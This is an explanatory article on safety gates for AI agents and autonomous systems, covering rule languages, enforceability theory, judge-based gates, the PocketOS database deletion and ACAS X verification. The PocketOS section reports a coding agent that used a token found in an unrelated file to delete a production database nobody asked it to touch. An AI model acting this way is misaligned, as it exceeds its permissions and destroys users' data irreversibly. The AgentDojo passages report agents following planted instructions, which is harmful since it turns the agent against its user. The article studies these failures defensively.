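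The rule is only as reliable as its test for family members, a short program that somebody has to write. If the program compares only first names and the user's son is called Bob, the rule will allow a payment to a new employee called Bob.

AWS writes its rules in a language called Cedar, which refuses every call by default. A call goes ahead only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. Even a simple rule can differ from what its author intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which an employee may process refunds of $500 or less, but the printed rule tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

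Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that had received risky programming requests. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two of the 25 categories, the programs did not contain the intended flaw. In the other 23, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

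In simulated household tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous action, and the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so these results are little evidence of how well the rules would work against dangers that nobody had described. When OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote the household rules, they caught only 71% of the hazards.

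### Which rules a gate can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any gate of this kind, however well they are written. Ray (2026) works out which ones in *What Can Be Enforced?*, starting from the sequence of actions that take effect. A gate is sound if no violation ever takes effect, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or changes anything in a sequence that obeys the rule. As with Black-Box Simplex, a useful gate needs both properties.

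Ray proves that a gate can have both properties if and only if two conditions hold. First, every violation of the rule must become certain at a definite step, after which nothing can put it right. Computer scientists call such a rule a "safety property". Second, the gate must be able to detect that step from its memory and the facts it can check. The theorem assumes that the gate's facts are correct and that an action cannot be undone once it has taken effect.

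For one half of the proof, if the gate can recognise the step at which a violation becomes certain, it refuses that step and allows everything else. For the other half, suppose that a sequence of actions breaks the rule, but that at every step it could still have gone on to obey it. A transparent gate has to allow every action, because at each step the sequence may still turn out to be compliant. The gate therefore lets the whole sequence through, so it is not sound.

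"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a rule of this kind. After the agent pays a supplier, the confirmation might arrive tomorrow or next year, so at no step is it certain that the rule has been broken. A gate that blocks the payment may stop one that the supplier would have confirmed. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, it cannot get the money back.

Older theory included a more powerful monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but Ray's gate has to decide at once. A designer can still replace the rule with a similar one that a gate can enforce, such as "no new payment until the supplier has confirmed the last one". The gate can then catch a violation at the second payment, so at most one payment is ever unconfirmed. A deadline helps less, because the gate can detect a missing confirmation but cannot make the supplier send it.

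Ray also considers whether software can check a set of rules before anyone uses them, starting with the basic question of whether they would ever block anything. No program can answer that question in every case if the rule language has two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. It can always be answered when the counters only rise and the rules compare each one only with fixed numbers, as spending caps do.

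### A cap of $1,000 a day for each recipient

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, with a limit of $1,000 a day to any one of them. If s is the amount the agent has already paid a supplier today and v is the proposed payment, the gate allows the payment when

s + v ≤ 1,000.

The agent pays one supplier $600 and then $300, which brings the running total, s, to $900. It then proposes another $200, which the gate refuses because the total would be $1,100. The refused payment does not count towards s, so the agent could still send $100. The gate can enforce this rule perfectly because a violation happens at a definite step, and detecting it requires only a running total for each supplier and a reliable clock.

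The agent can also pay ten suppliers $1,000 each in a day, $10,000 in total, without breaking the rule. The cap therefore suits a company worried about overpaying one supplier, but it does not limit the total loss, just as limits on single orders did not contain Citigroup's basket. A second cap on all payments together would limit the total, but it would also cause false interventions on days when many genuine invoices fall due. The theorem does not help choose between the two caps, because both are equally enforceable.

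The rule should also define "day". If the limit resets at midnight, an agent could pay a supplier $1,000 at 23:59 and another $1,000 at 00:01. Limiting the total paid over the past 24 hours would prevent this.

Cedar cannot express either cap, because it evaluates each request independently of earlier ones. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with rules that can count and add up past calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes how such a rule can fail. Suppose an agent with a $5,000 cap sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero each time and allows all three. A rule that adds up requested transfers, which differs from the first by one word, refuses the third.

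AWS's payment service for agents deducts a payment from the budget before signing it. If the signing fails, the service restores the amount, according to AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*.

InfoQ reports that the automated tools for analysing Cedar rules do not work on Dogwood's history-based conditions, though Ray's result suggests that such analysis is possible in principle for simple caps. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the history on its service covers only a single session, which the calling program defines, and that a new session starts a new count. If the company's agent opened a new session for each batch of invoices, the daily cap would in practice apply to each batch separately.

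It is easy to write a rule that measures the wrong quantity. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes controls for an imaginary private bank, including a $60,000 limit on trades in one session, but the printed rule adds up a cost field in requests for market prices instead of in trades.

Correcting that field would not be enough. Five of the sample rules are separate permits for trading, and Cedar needs only one matching permit to allow a trade. Another of the five permits any trade below $25,000 without an adviser's approval. If the bank installed the rules together as printed, the agent could keep making $15,000 trades after it had passed $60,000. The cap would stop those trades only if it were written as a "forbid" rule.

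The bank's approval rule has a similar weakness. Each approval covers one trade, but the rule does not check which one, so an adviser's approval of a $30,000 purchase could let through a $300,000 purchase of something else. A sample rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* is stricter, requiring the stock and number of shares to match what the person approved within the past hour.

### When a fallible judge decides

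Some rules depend on meaning even when the action is only text. Enforcing "Never email customers' personal data to an outsider" requires a way to identify personal data. As with the learned gates on robots, a model usually scores each proposed action, and the gate blocks those that score above a threshold.

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to find the lowest possible rate of false blocks for each rate of misses, given a fixed judge and a fixed mix of proposals. These pairs of rates form a frontier that no rule based on the same information can improve on.

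The judge's quality can greatly affect how many harmless calls a gate blocks. Ray tested several judges on 60 tool calls, with thresholds intended to miss no more than 10% of violations. A judge with 3 billion parameters blocked 58% of the harmless calls, while a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family blocked 3%. A harder test used 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. Google's Gemma 2 9B, one of the better judges, blocked 78% of the harmless instructions to meet the same target. A working gate might do better, because the judges in this test received each instruction without the surrounding conversation.

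A strict target also needs a surprising number of examples. Ray's procedure takes n known violations, ranks them by score from the lowest, and sets the threshold at the score in position

(n + 1) × δ, rounded down,

where δ is the share of violations that the gate may miss. With 17 examples and a target of 5%, the position is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. No threshold is then low enough, and the gate has to block everything. This happened to all 23 judges in the AgentDojo test.

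Longer tasks require more examples of violations. To keep the chance of missing any violation below 10% over 20 steps, the procedure allows a 0.5% chance per step, so the designer needs at least 199 examples before the gate can let any action through. The guarantee also requires future violations to resemble the examples.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

The frontier describes a single decision, but an agent that meets a refusal usually tries something else. Ray shows why this matters with two imaginary agents that behave identically without a gate and get identical scores from the judge. When a gate refuses their first proposal, one agent stops and the other may propose a new violation. The second agent needs more supervision, but the earlier records don't distinguish them. AWS lets customers run a rule in a mode that only logs its decisions. The log would show which calls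 the rule would have refused, but not what the agent would have tried after a refusal.

Ray then ran a small open model as an agent through 949 AgentDojo tasks, with no gate and with each of two gates. In each task, something the agent read contained a planted instruction that the user had not given. The gates used different judges and different thresholds.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Planted instruction succeeded | User's task completed |
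|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict gate clearly worked, but it also greatly reduced task completion. In the 560 tasks that involved office work, no planted instruction succeeded even without a gate. The strict gate still blocked 85% of the calls in those tasks and cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate's improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

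Ray repeated the other 389 tasks to compare outcomes one by one. Thirty-four planted instructions succeeded only without the strict gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the successes that occurred only with a gate to refusals that led the agent to take different steps. Some may be due to variation between runs, since the agent without a gate followed 45 planted instructions the first time and 38 the second. Neither explanation changes the theoretical point that a designer has to run the agent and the gate together to find out how they perform.

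### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder described the deletion the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Its hosting provider, Railway, published its own account soon afterwards (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

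The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it found a mismatched credential, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a storage disk) on Railway's servers, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed permission from Railway to do this. It searched the computer and found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the database customers were using. Railway's system accepted the token and carried out the request without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

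The backups that Crane could see disappeared with the volume, and the most recent one he could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct their records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the database, which both Crane and Railway confirmed, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

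### What stood between the agent and the database

Several protections existed, but none of them applied to this request.

| Protection | State on 24 April | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Present | None; nothing enforced them |
| Confirmation and a 48-hour delay | Present on Railway's website, absent from its API | None; the agent used the API |
| Check that the token was valid | Present | Passed |
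| Limit on what the token could do | Narrower tokens existed; this one covered the whole account | None |
| Backups outside the volume | Held by Railway, but apparently unavailable to Crane | Allowed a later recovery |

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply, which lists the instructions it had broken. The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model composed it afterwards. One instruction it quotes forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code. The agent deleted the volume with a request to Railway, not a git command, so a hard gate that enforced this instruction as written would have allowed the deletion.

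A tool-call gate with a broader rule might have stopped the deletion. But the agent sent the request with curl, a general-purpose program for contacting web services, so the gate would have had to detect the deletion inside an otherwise ordinary command. A gate that blocked all contact with unlisted services would avoid this problem, but it would interrupt much of a programmer's normal work.

A limit on the credential is more reliable because the service itself enforces it. The agent has to present a token whether it uses a website, an approved tool or a raw request, and Railway can refuse any action the token does not cover. This check does not require memory or any judgement about the agent's intentions.

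Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered such limits. Crane created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete a database. He writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious. A token restricted to the staging environment would presumably have prevented the deletion.

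Those restrictions limit where a token works, but Crane needed a restriction on what the token could do. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a token restricted to that service might have been able to delete its database. Railway offered finer permissions on tokens for outside applications that connect through a user's account, but the token in the file was not one of these.

The two accounts of the backups also differ. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. If so, the data was safer than Crane had reason to believe, but a backup does not help a customer who cannot find or restore it when it is needed.

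### Making deletion reversible

Railway's API had behaved as documented. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes*, published on 1 May 2026, announced that the same two-day period for cancelling a deletion now covers the API. This changes the problem that Ray's theorem describes, because a deletion is no longer irreversible when the gate allows it. Railway can hold the action back, as the older monitors could, until the period ends. PocketOS would have noticed its deletion within minutes, but a company might not miss a rarely used archive until the two days had passed. The delay also does not protect against an agent that connects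 to a database directly and erases its contents.

Crane also wants services to demand a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions is typing the volume's name, but an agent can do that as easily as it can supply a token. A message to the owner's phone would be harder to answer, unless the agent has access to the phone's messages. An owner who got many such messages a day, though, might start approving them without reading them, as Citigroup's trader did with the pop-ups.

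For agents, Railway recommends a separate connection with a fixed set of tools and short-lived access to the projects that the user selects. Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That can be true only of actions the agent takes through the connection. If the agent can read a file containing a token for the whole account, it can bypass the connection and send requests straight to the API, as happened in April.

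## How gates are tested, and what each test can show

When an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway's API behaved as documented, so it would have passed a test against its documentation. To find the problem in advance, someone would have had to question whether a single request should be able to permanently delete a customer's data.

Most testing methods are better at checking the gate as written than at checking whether its boundary is in the right place.

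| Method | Tests the gate as written? | Tests the choice of boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Cases just inside and outside the limit | Yes | No |
| Errors planted in the rules | Indirectly, by checking the tests | No |
| Formal proof | Yes, for every case in the model | Only if the theorem is about the harm itself |
| Injected sensor and timing faults | Yes | Partly, by breaking assumptions behind the limit |
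| Automated search for failures | Yes | Yes, if testers search for harm and not only for broken rules |
| Replay of recordings | Yes | Partly, mainly for false interventions |
| Closed-loop simulation | Yes | Yes, as far as the simulation is realistic |
| Silent running beside a live system | Yes | Partly, mainly for false interventions |
| Monitoring in service | Yes | Yes, but people may be hurt first |

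### Cases around the limit, and planted errors

The easiest test puts the system just inside the limit and then just outside it. The car approaching a wall needs v²/2a + vτ to stop, which is 35 metres at 20 m/s, so its gate should do nothing at 35.1 metres and brake at 34.9. Testers have to repeat this at other speeds because the stopping distance changes to 11 metres at 10 m/s and 71 metres at 30 m/s. Otherwise, a gate that always braked at 35 metres would pass every test at 20 m/s, even though the car would hit the wall at 30 m/s.

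These tests catch slips such as the AWS refund rule that refused refunds of exactly $500. But testers take the limit from the specification, so they can't discover that the specification is wrong. The gate would still pass even though the car needs 60 metres on a wet road.

Testers can check their own tests by planting errors in the rules and counting how many the tests catch, a method called mutation testing. Suppose the car's gate has three faulty copies. One leaves out the braking delay, one doubles the strength of the brakes, and one always brakes at 35 metres. Tests at 20 m/s catch the first two, but the third passes until someone adds a test at another speed. A high score means that the tests would catch errors like the planted ones, but it doesn't show whether the rules and the tests share a mistake.

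### Proving which advice is safe: ACAS X

A proof can cover every case within a model of the world. An instructive example is ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the collision-avoidance equipment on large passenger aircraft. It advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, and it is a soft gate because the pilot carries out the advice.

The designers of ACAS X had a computer work out the advice instead of writing it as rules. They gave near-collisions a large penalty and alerts a small one, and the computer calculated which advice had the best expected score in each situation. This produced an enormous table of scores. In flight, ACAS X looks up the nearest entries and interpolates between them.

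In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked closely with the system's developers to check the ACAS X table. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The table had 648.6 billion grid points, far too many to prove safe one by one, so they first worked from the geometry alone.

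For each piece of advice, they worked out a safe region: the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near-collision. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight towards each other, and closing at 800 feet per second. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g or more, about 8 ft/s². Once the aircraft reaches the advised rate, its gain in height after t seconds is at least

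25t − 25²/(2 × 8) ≈ 25t − 39 feet.

Gaining 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds, during which the aircraft close by more than 4,400 feet. They must still be 500 feet apart at that point, so the advice is safe only if it comes when they are at least about 5,000 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, this minimum rises to about 9,000 feet. The researchers' model is stricter because it allows for the pilot accelerating in the wrong direction during the delay.

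They then used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to show that no near-collision can happen if ACAS X gives each piece of advice only inside the safe region for that advice. They wrote each region in two equivalent forms. One refers to every future moment, which suits the proof. The other needs only arithmetic on the current positions and speeds, so a computer can apply it to billions of grid points.

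### What the comparison found

Finally, Jeannin and colleagues compared the table with the safe regions. They counted a grid point as a counterexample if the table's advice fell outside its safe region when some other advice would have been inside its own. Assuming a three-second pilot delay, they found 15.16 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points. The other 97.7% were not all safe, because they included points where no advice was inside its safe region.

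In one counterexample, a climbing aircraft was on course to pass safely through another's altitude, but the table advised the pilot not to climb. Levelling off led to a near-collision about 20 seconds later. A major cause was the table's poor estimate of horizontal timing, and the developers began to improve that part of the system. They also received simulation tests built from the counterexamples.

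Many counterexamples were false alarms because the 2015 analysis used too strict a condition. It assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice for ever, whereas ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore relaxed the condition so that advice could pass if later advice could still prevent the near-collision. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Testing all the grid points took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

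This work tested the choice of boundary as well as the table, because the theorem is about near-collisions rather than the scores the designers had optimised. It still assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line and that the sensors are perfect. The comparison also covers only grid points, and interpolation between them can produce advice that is not the best choice at any neighbouring point. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test but "not a verification".

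*Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2017) removed some of these limits. Its proof allows both aircraft to turn and to change their vertical speed unpredictably. The team, which was independently checking ACAS X, applied the proof to encounters in which both aircraft carried a prototype of the system. Of 589,560 states, 29,295 were counterexamples, and 3,301 of those led to near-collisions in a full simulation.

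In all 3,301 cases, the aircraft were closing slowly, at 10 to 200 feet per second horizontally, so they stayed near each other for longer than the designers had assumed. At 100 feet per second, for example, they can take ten seconds to get clear. The developers were working on a correction when the paper appeared. The counts do not give a failure rate in service, because the researchers chose the states rather than drawing them from real traffic. But according to Kouskoulas and colleagues, the method found hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions in early versions that standard simulation had missed.

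The main drawback of the original proof was the human labour, which *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts at hundreds of hours. The same paper presents a way to derive such regions automatically. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the proofs to an intruder that acts independently and may get in the way.

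### Replacing the table with a neural network

The full ACAS X table needs hundreds of gigabytes, but a modern flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's advice in much less space, although a network may get some of it wrong.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a proved control strategy as the specification for a neural network. If the network can be shown to choose only actions the strategy permits, the strategy's safety proof also applies to the network, with no time limit. When the method was tested on networks for vertical collision avoidance, some scenarios passed, and for the unsafe ones the software listed every region where the network could act unsafely. The method checks continuous regions, so it leaves no gaps between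 grid points.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, accept that the network will make mistakes. They compare it with the original table at every grid point and store corrections for the points it gets wrong in a small lookup table, which the system checks first. The best networks got at least 97% of the entries right. The combined system matches the original table at every grid point and takes up less than a tenth of the original's space for vertical advice, and almost a thousandth for horizontal advice.

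The original table is the specification here, so the combined system would reproduce any bad advice in it exactly. Christensen and colleagues used simplified open-source tables, but the same would be true of the ACAS X versions in which Jeannin and colleagues found counterexamples.

### Proving the switch, and breaking its assumptions

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, NASA researchers Slagel, White and colleagues prove a general theorem about the Simplex design, in which a trusted controller takes over from an untrusted one. They treat the untrusted controller as a black box. Engineers have to prove that the system starts safely, that it stays safe between the monitor's checks, and that the trusted controller can keep it safe from any state in which it might take over. It then follows from the theorem that the whole system is safe.

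The researchers applied it to three drone examples: following another drone, passing one head-on, and staying inside a circular airspace. In the first, they found that the proof needed an upper limit on the time between checks. An engineer focused on the switching distance could easily have missed this.

The switching distance has to allow for the delay between checks. Suppose the following drone can be up to V faster than the leader, brakes at A, and has a monitor that checks every τ seconds. It could close by Vτ before the next check and by another V²/2A while braking. With V = 10 m/s, A = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, it needs 15 metres on top of the required separation. The formula printed in the paper simplifies to V²/2A − Aτ²/2, which gives only 9.4 metres, and gives a shorter distance when checks are less frequent. Either the formula contains a misprint or the proved model differs from this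 simple description. A theorem prover can confirm that a formula follows from a model, but a person still has to judge whether the formula makes sense.

Such proofs also assume that the monitor runs on time and receives correct data. Fault injection tests these assumptions by delaying, freezing or falsifying an input. If testers add 0.2 seconds to the car's braking delay, the car needs another 4 metres to stop. A crash in this test could mean that the gate failed to notice late data, or that its designers had assumed too short a delay. Fault injection can therefore expose a wrong boundary, but only for faults that testers think to inject.

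Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, designed a system to protect the gate from timing faults and cyber-attacks in the learned component, a neural network. They ran the network and the gate in two isolated compartments on one chip. The network's compartment used a general-purpose operating system with unpredictable response times. The other contained the sensor and motor controls, the monitor and a simple backup controller, for which the design guarantees a response within a fixed time.

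The team built two versions, one for a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm and one for a rover with a camera and lidar. For the pendulum, they could calculate the region from which the backup controller would recover its balance, and the system switched to that controller before the pendulum left the region. The rover was too complicated for that calculation, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. In both systems, the backup controller coped with the learned controller's unsafe behaviour, which is useful evidence that the switch works on real hardware. The evidence that the switching boundary is in the right place is stronger for the pendulum, where the boundary was calculated, than for the rover, where it depends more on the designers' judgement.

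### How much failure-free testing is enough

When engineers cannot prove something, they count. Suppose a gate has an unknown probability p of failing in each trial, and n independent trials produce no failures. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Even if all 2,000 or so automatic recoveries in the 2010 Auto GCAS tests had succeeded, the true failure rate could have been as high as 0.15%. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to fly that many. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

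A gate can make the testing more manageable. Suppose the decision component proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the gate misses one dangerous proposal in a million. If these failures are independent, the system fails once in a billion hours. Testers could support the gate's figure with three million simulated dangerous proposals, which are much easier to produce than three billion flying hours.

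The calculation depends heavily on this independence. If one dangerous proposal in a thousand comes from a sensor fault that also keeps the gate from detecting the danger, the system fails about once in a million hours, a thousand times as often as it would if the failures were independent. The calculation also requires trials that resemble real use, because three million easy cases would provide little evidence about how the gate handles a hard one.

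### Search, replay and simulation

Random trials often miss the rarest failures, so engineers also use software to search for them. The software adjusts the positions, speeds and timing in a simulated encounter and keeps the changes that bring the system closer to failure. The definition of failure determines what the search can find. A search for broken rules alone, for example, would have missed the collisions in which a car obeyed all of Mobileye's RSS rules.

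A search that finds no failures does not give a failure rate, however long it runs. The 3/n rule requires trials drawn at random from the conditions of use, but testers searching for failures deliberately choose unusual conditions. For the same reason, a search that finds thousands of failures does not show that they are common.

Replay uses recordings of real journeys, so the inputs are realistic, and testers can compare two versions of a gate on the same data. However, nothing in a recording can react to the gate. If the gate would have braked 12 seconds into a drive, the rest of the recording still shows a car that did not brake. Replay is therefore good for counting the first interventions in each journey but poor for judging what would have happened next.

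In a closed-loop simulation, the vehicle, its surroundings and the decision component all respond to what the gate does. This is essential for testing software agents, which may try something else after a refusal. However, the other drivers, the road and the sensors are all models. If the simulator and the gate's limit are both based on a dry road, the car will stop in time on every run and the error will go unnoticed.

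### A limit on needless interventions

Most guarantees about gates concern missed dangers, but *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) offers one about needless interventions. Its filter randomly samples many ways the vehicle could continue after the proposed action. It allows the action if at least one of them is safe, and otherwise switches to a safe plan that it stored earlier.

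By the same reasoning as for 3/n, if N random continuations all end badly, safe ones are probably rare. The test draws 757 at each step. If all of them end badly, the share of safe continuations is below 10% with near certainty, and below about 0.4% with 95% confidence.

They tested the filter on a learned controller directing cars through a junction without traffic lights. Each row of the table covers 100 cases.

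| Cars | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with the filter | Cases in which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 |

The filter must have acted in every case that would otherwise have ended in a collision. With five cars, it therefore also acted in 23 of the 85 cases that would have ended safely, a false-intervention rate of 27%. The guarantee does not rule this out, because it limits how often a random draw would have been safe, and a safe way through may exist even if random draws seldom hit it.

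Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how the filter draws its samples and is not an absolute measure of caution. In another test, they compared two sampling methods that had the same guarantee. The filter intervened at 4,672 positions on a map with the first method and at 5,730 with the second. With the second, the robot got stuck and never reached its goal. There were no collisions in the 100 cases at the junction, which is encouraging but still compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%.

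### Conformal calibration of learned filters

Conformal calibration ranks known hazards by danger score to set a learned filter's threshold, as Ray's procedure does for software agents. If the designer has n recorded hazards that were not used in training, and a new hazard comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The filter therefore misses the new hazard with probability at most 1/(n + 1) when the threshold is set at the lowest recorded score.

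To calibrate a gate to a miss rate of at most δ, the designer needs at least 1/δ − 1 hazard examples, according to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026). A miss rate of one in a million would require 999,999 examples, so calibration is difficult in much the same way as counting failure-free hours.

Calibration sets the threshold but does not change other parts of the boundary. People must label the recorded hazards, and an unlabelled hazard has no effect on the result. Calibration also requires new cases to resemble the old ones. Successive moments in a journey violate this condition because each depends on the one before and on what the filter did.

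Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, deal with this by adjusting the filter as it runs. After each step, the filter compares its earlier prediction of safety with a new estimate. It then updates its permitted error rate, αₜ, by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 if the prediction was too optimistic and 0 otherwise. A run of errors lowers αₜ, so the filter requires a larger margin before it allows an action.

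The share of errors settles at the target, α, over a long period, but may not over a short one. With a starting rate of 0.2 and the values used in one experiment (α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05), the share could still be 17 percentage points above the target after 100 steps and 1.7 points above it after 1,000. A vehicle can crash well within 100 steps, so the researchers rightly call this a "soft" guarantee.

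In a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the unfiltered controller spent an average of 287 steps in states rated unsafe and reached 5.9 goals. A filter with a fixed threshold reduced these figures to 140 and 1.2, and the strictest adaptive filter reduced them to 20 and 0.8. The adaptive filter therefore removed most of the unsafe steps that remained under the fixed filter while reaching only slightly fewer goals, but both filters prevented the car from reaching most of the goals it reached without one. The safety ratings came from the same learned estimate that the filters used, so the experiment does not establish how many collisions each filter prevented.

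A driving filter that uses calibrated predictions can still allow unsafe journeys. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tests two versions of a cruise-control filter. With the first, 149 of 180 episodes were safe. With the second, which was calibrated on whole episodes, 170 were safe, and the emergency fallback was used almost as rarely, on about 1.4% of steps. The paper does not claim a guarantee for either version in closed-loop driving.

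Calibration can also delay the fallback. The robot in *CoCoNav* (2026) moves through crowds with a main plan and a contingency plan, and tests both against error limits that it updates as it goes. It brakes only if both plans fail the test. This helps where sudden braking is disruptive, but the robot then relies on the error limits being right for the contingency plan too.

### Silent running and monitoring in service

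In silent running, a gate only records what it would have done, as with the collision-avoidance system on the X-62A. This is the best way to estimate the rate of false interventions because the sensors and conditions are real. If a gate runs for 10,000 hours without a false intervention, the true rate is probably below three per 10,000 hours.

Running a gate silently is much less informative about missed interventions. Real dangers are rare, and the ones the gate misses are found only if someone reviews the recordings. A silent gate also never uses its fallback, so Cruise could have run its collision software this way for years without learning that pulling over might drag someone.

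Monitoring a gate after it goes live can reveal harm that nobody included in a specification or a simulator. To turn incidents into a rate, engineers also have to count the occasions on which the gate could have failed. They can also learn from assumptions that fail without causing a crash. If a following-distance rule assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s², the company can count how often cars do. Each case is evidence against the boundary the rule sets. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, asks companies to track such measurements and tie them to specific safety claims.

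### Safety cases and retesting after a change

Those claims belong to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The car's safety case might begin with the claim that it will not hit a stationary obstacle. This depends on the gate always keeping the car at least v²/2a + vτ away, and on that distance being enough on the roads where the car will drive. Tests of boundary cases and a proof of the code support the first claim. The second needs other evidence, such as braking tests on wet roads and measurements of the delay.

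Guidance increasingly recommends more than testing a system against its specification. AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems, treats validating the safety requirements and verifying that the model meets them as separate tasks. According to Christensen and colleagues, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, wants learned components tested against a formal specification and evidence that they behave reliably throughout the operating domain, including in unusual cases.

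A safety case can still leave the boundary largely unexamined. Christensen and colleagues describe a safety case for a neural version of ACAS X in which the original table is the specification and exact agreement with it counts as exhaustive verification. The argument then needs separate evidence that the table gives good advice. Jeannin, Kouskoulas and their colleagues were investigating whether it does, but they had little to measure the advice against. Kouskoulas and colleagues note that ACAS X had no precise requirements, only the informal aim of improving on its predecessor.

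Test results also go out of date. Waymo's school-bus fault showed that engineers have to retest a gate after changing anything that supplies its inputs, such as a sensor, a map or a prediction model.

How much engineers must repeat after a change depends on the kind of evidence. The safe regions for ACAS X do not depend on the table, so engineers must compare a new version of the table with those regions but do not need a new proof. If they rewrite the formulas instead, they may be able to transfer the old proof, as *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) does for one of the ACAS X theorems. Statistical evidence is less durable. A retrained scoring model ranks hazards differently, so engineers must recalibrate its threshold, and after a substantial change they must restart the count of failure-free hours from zero.
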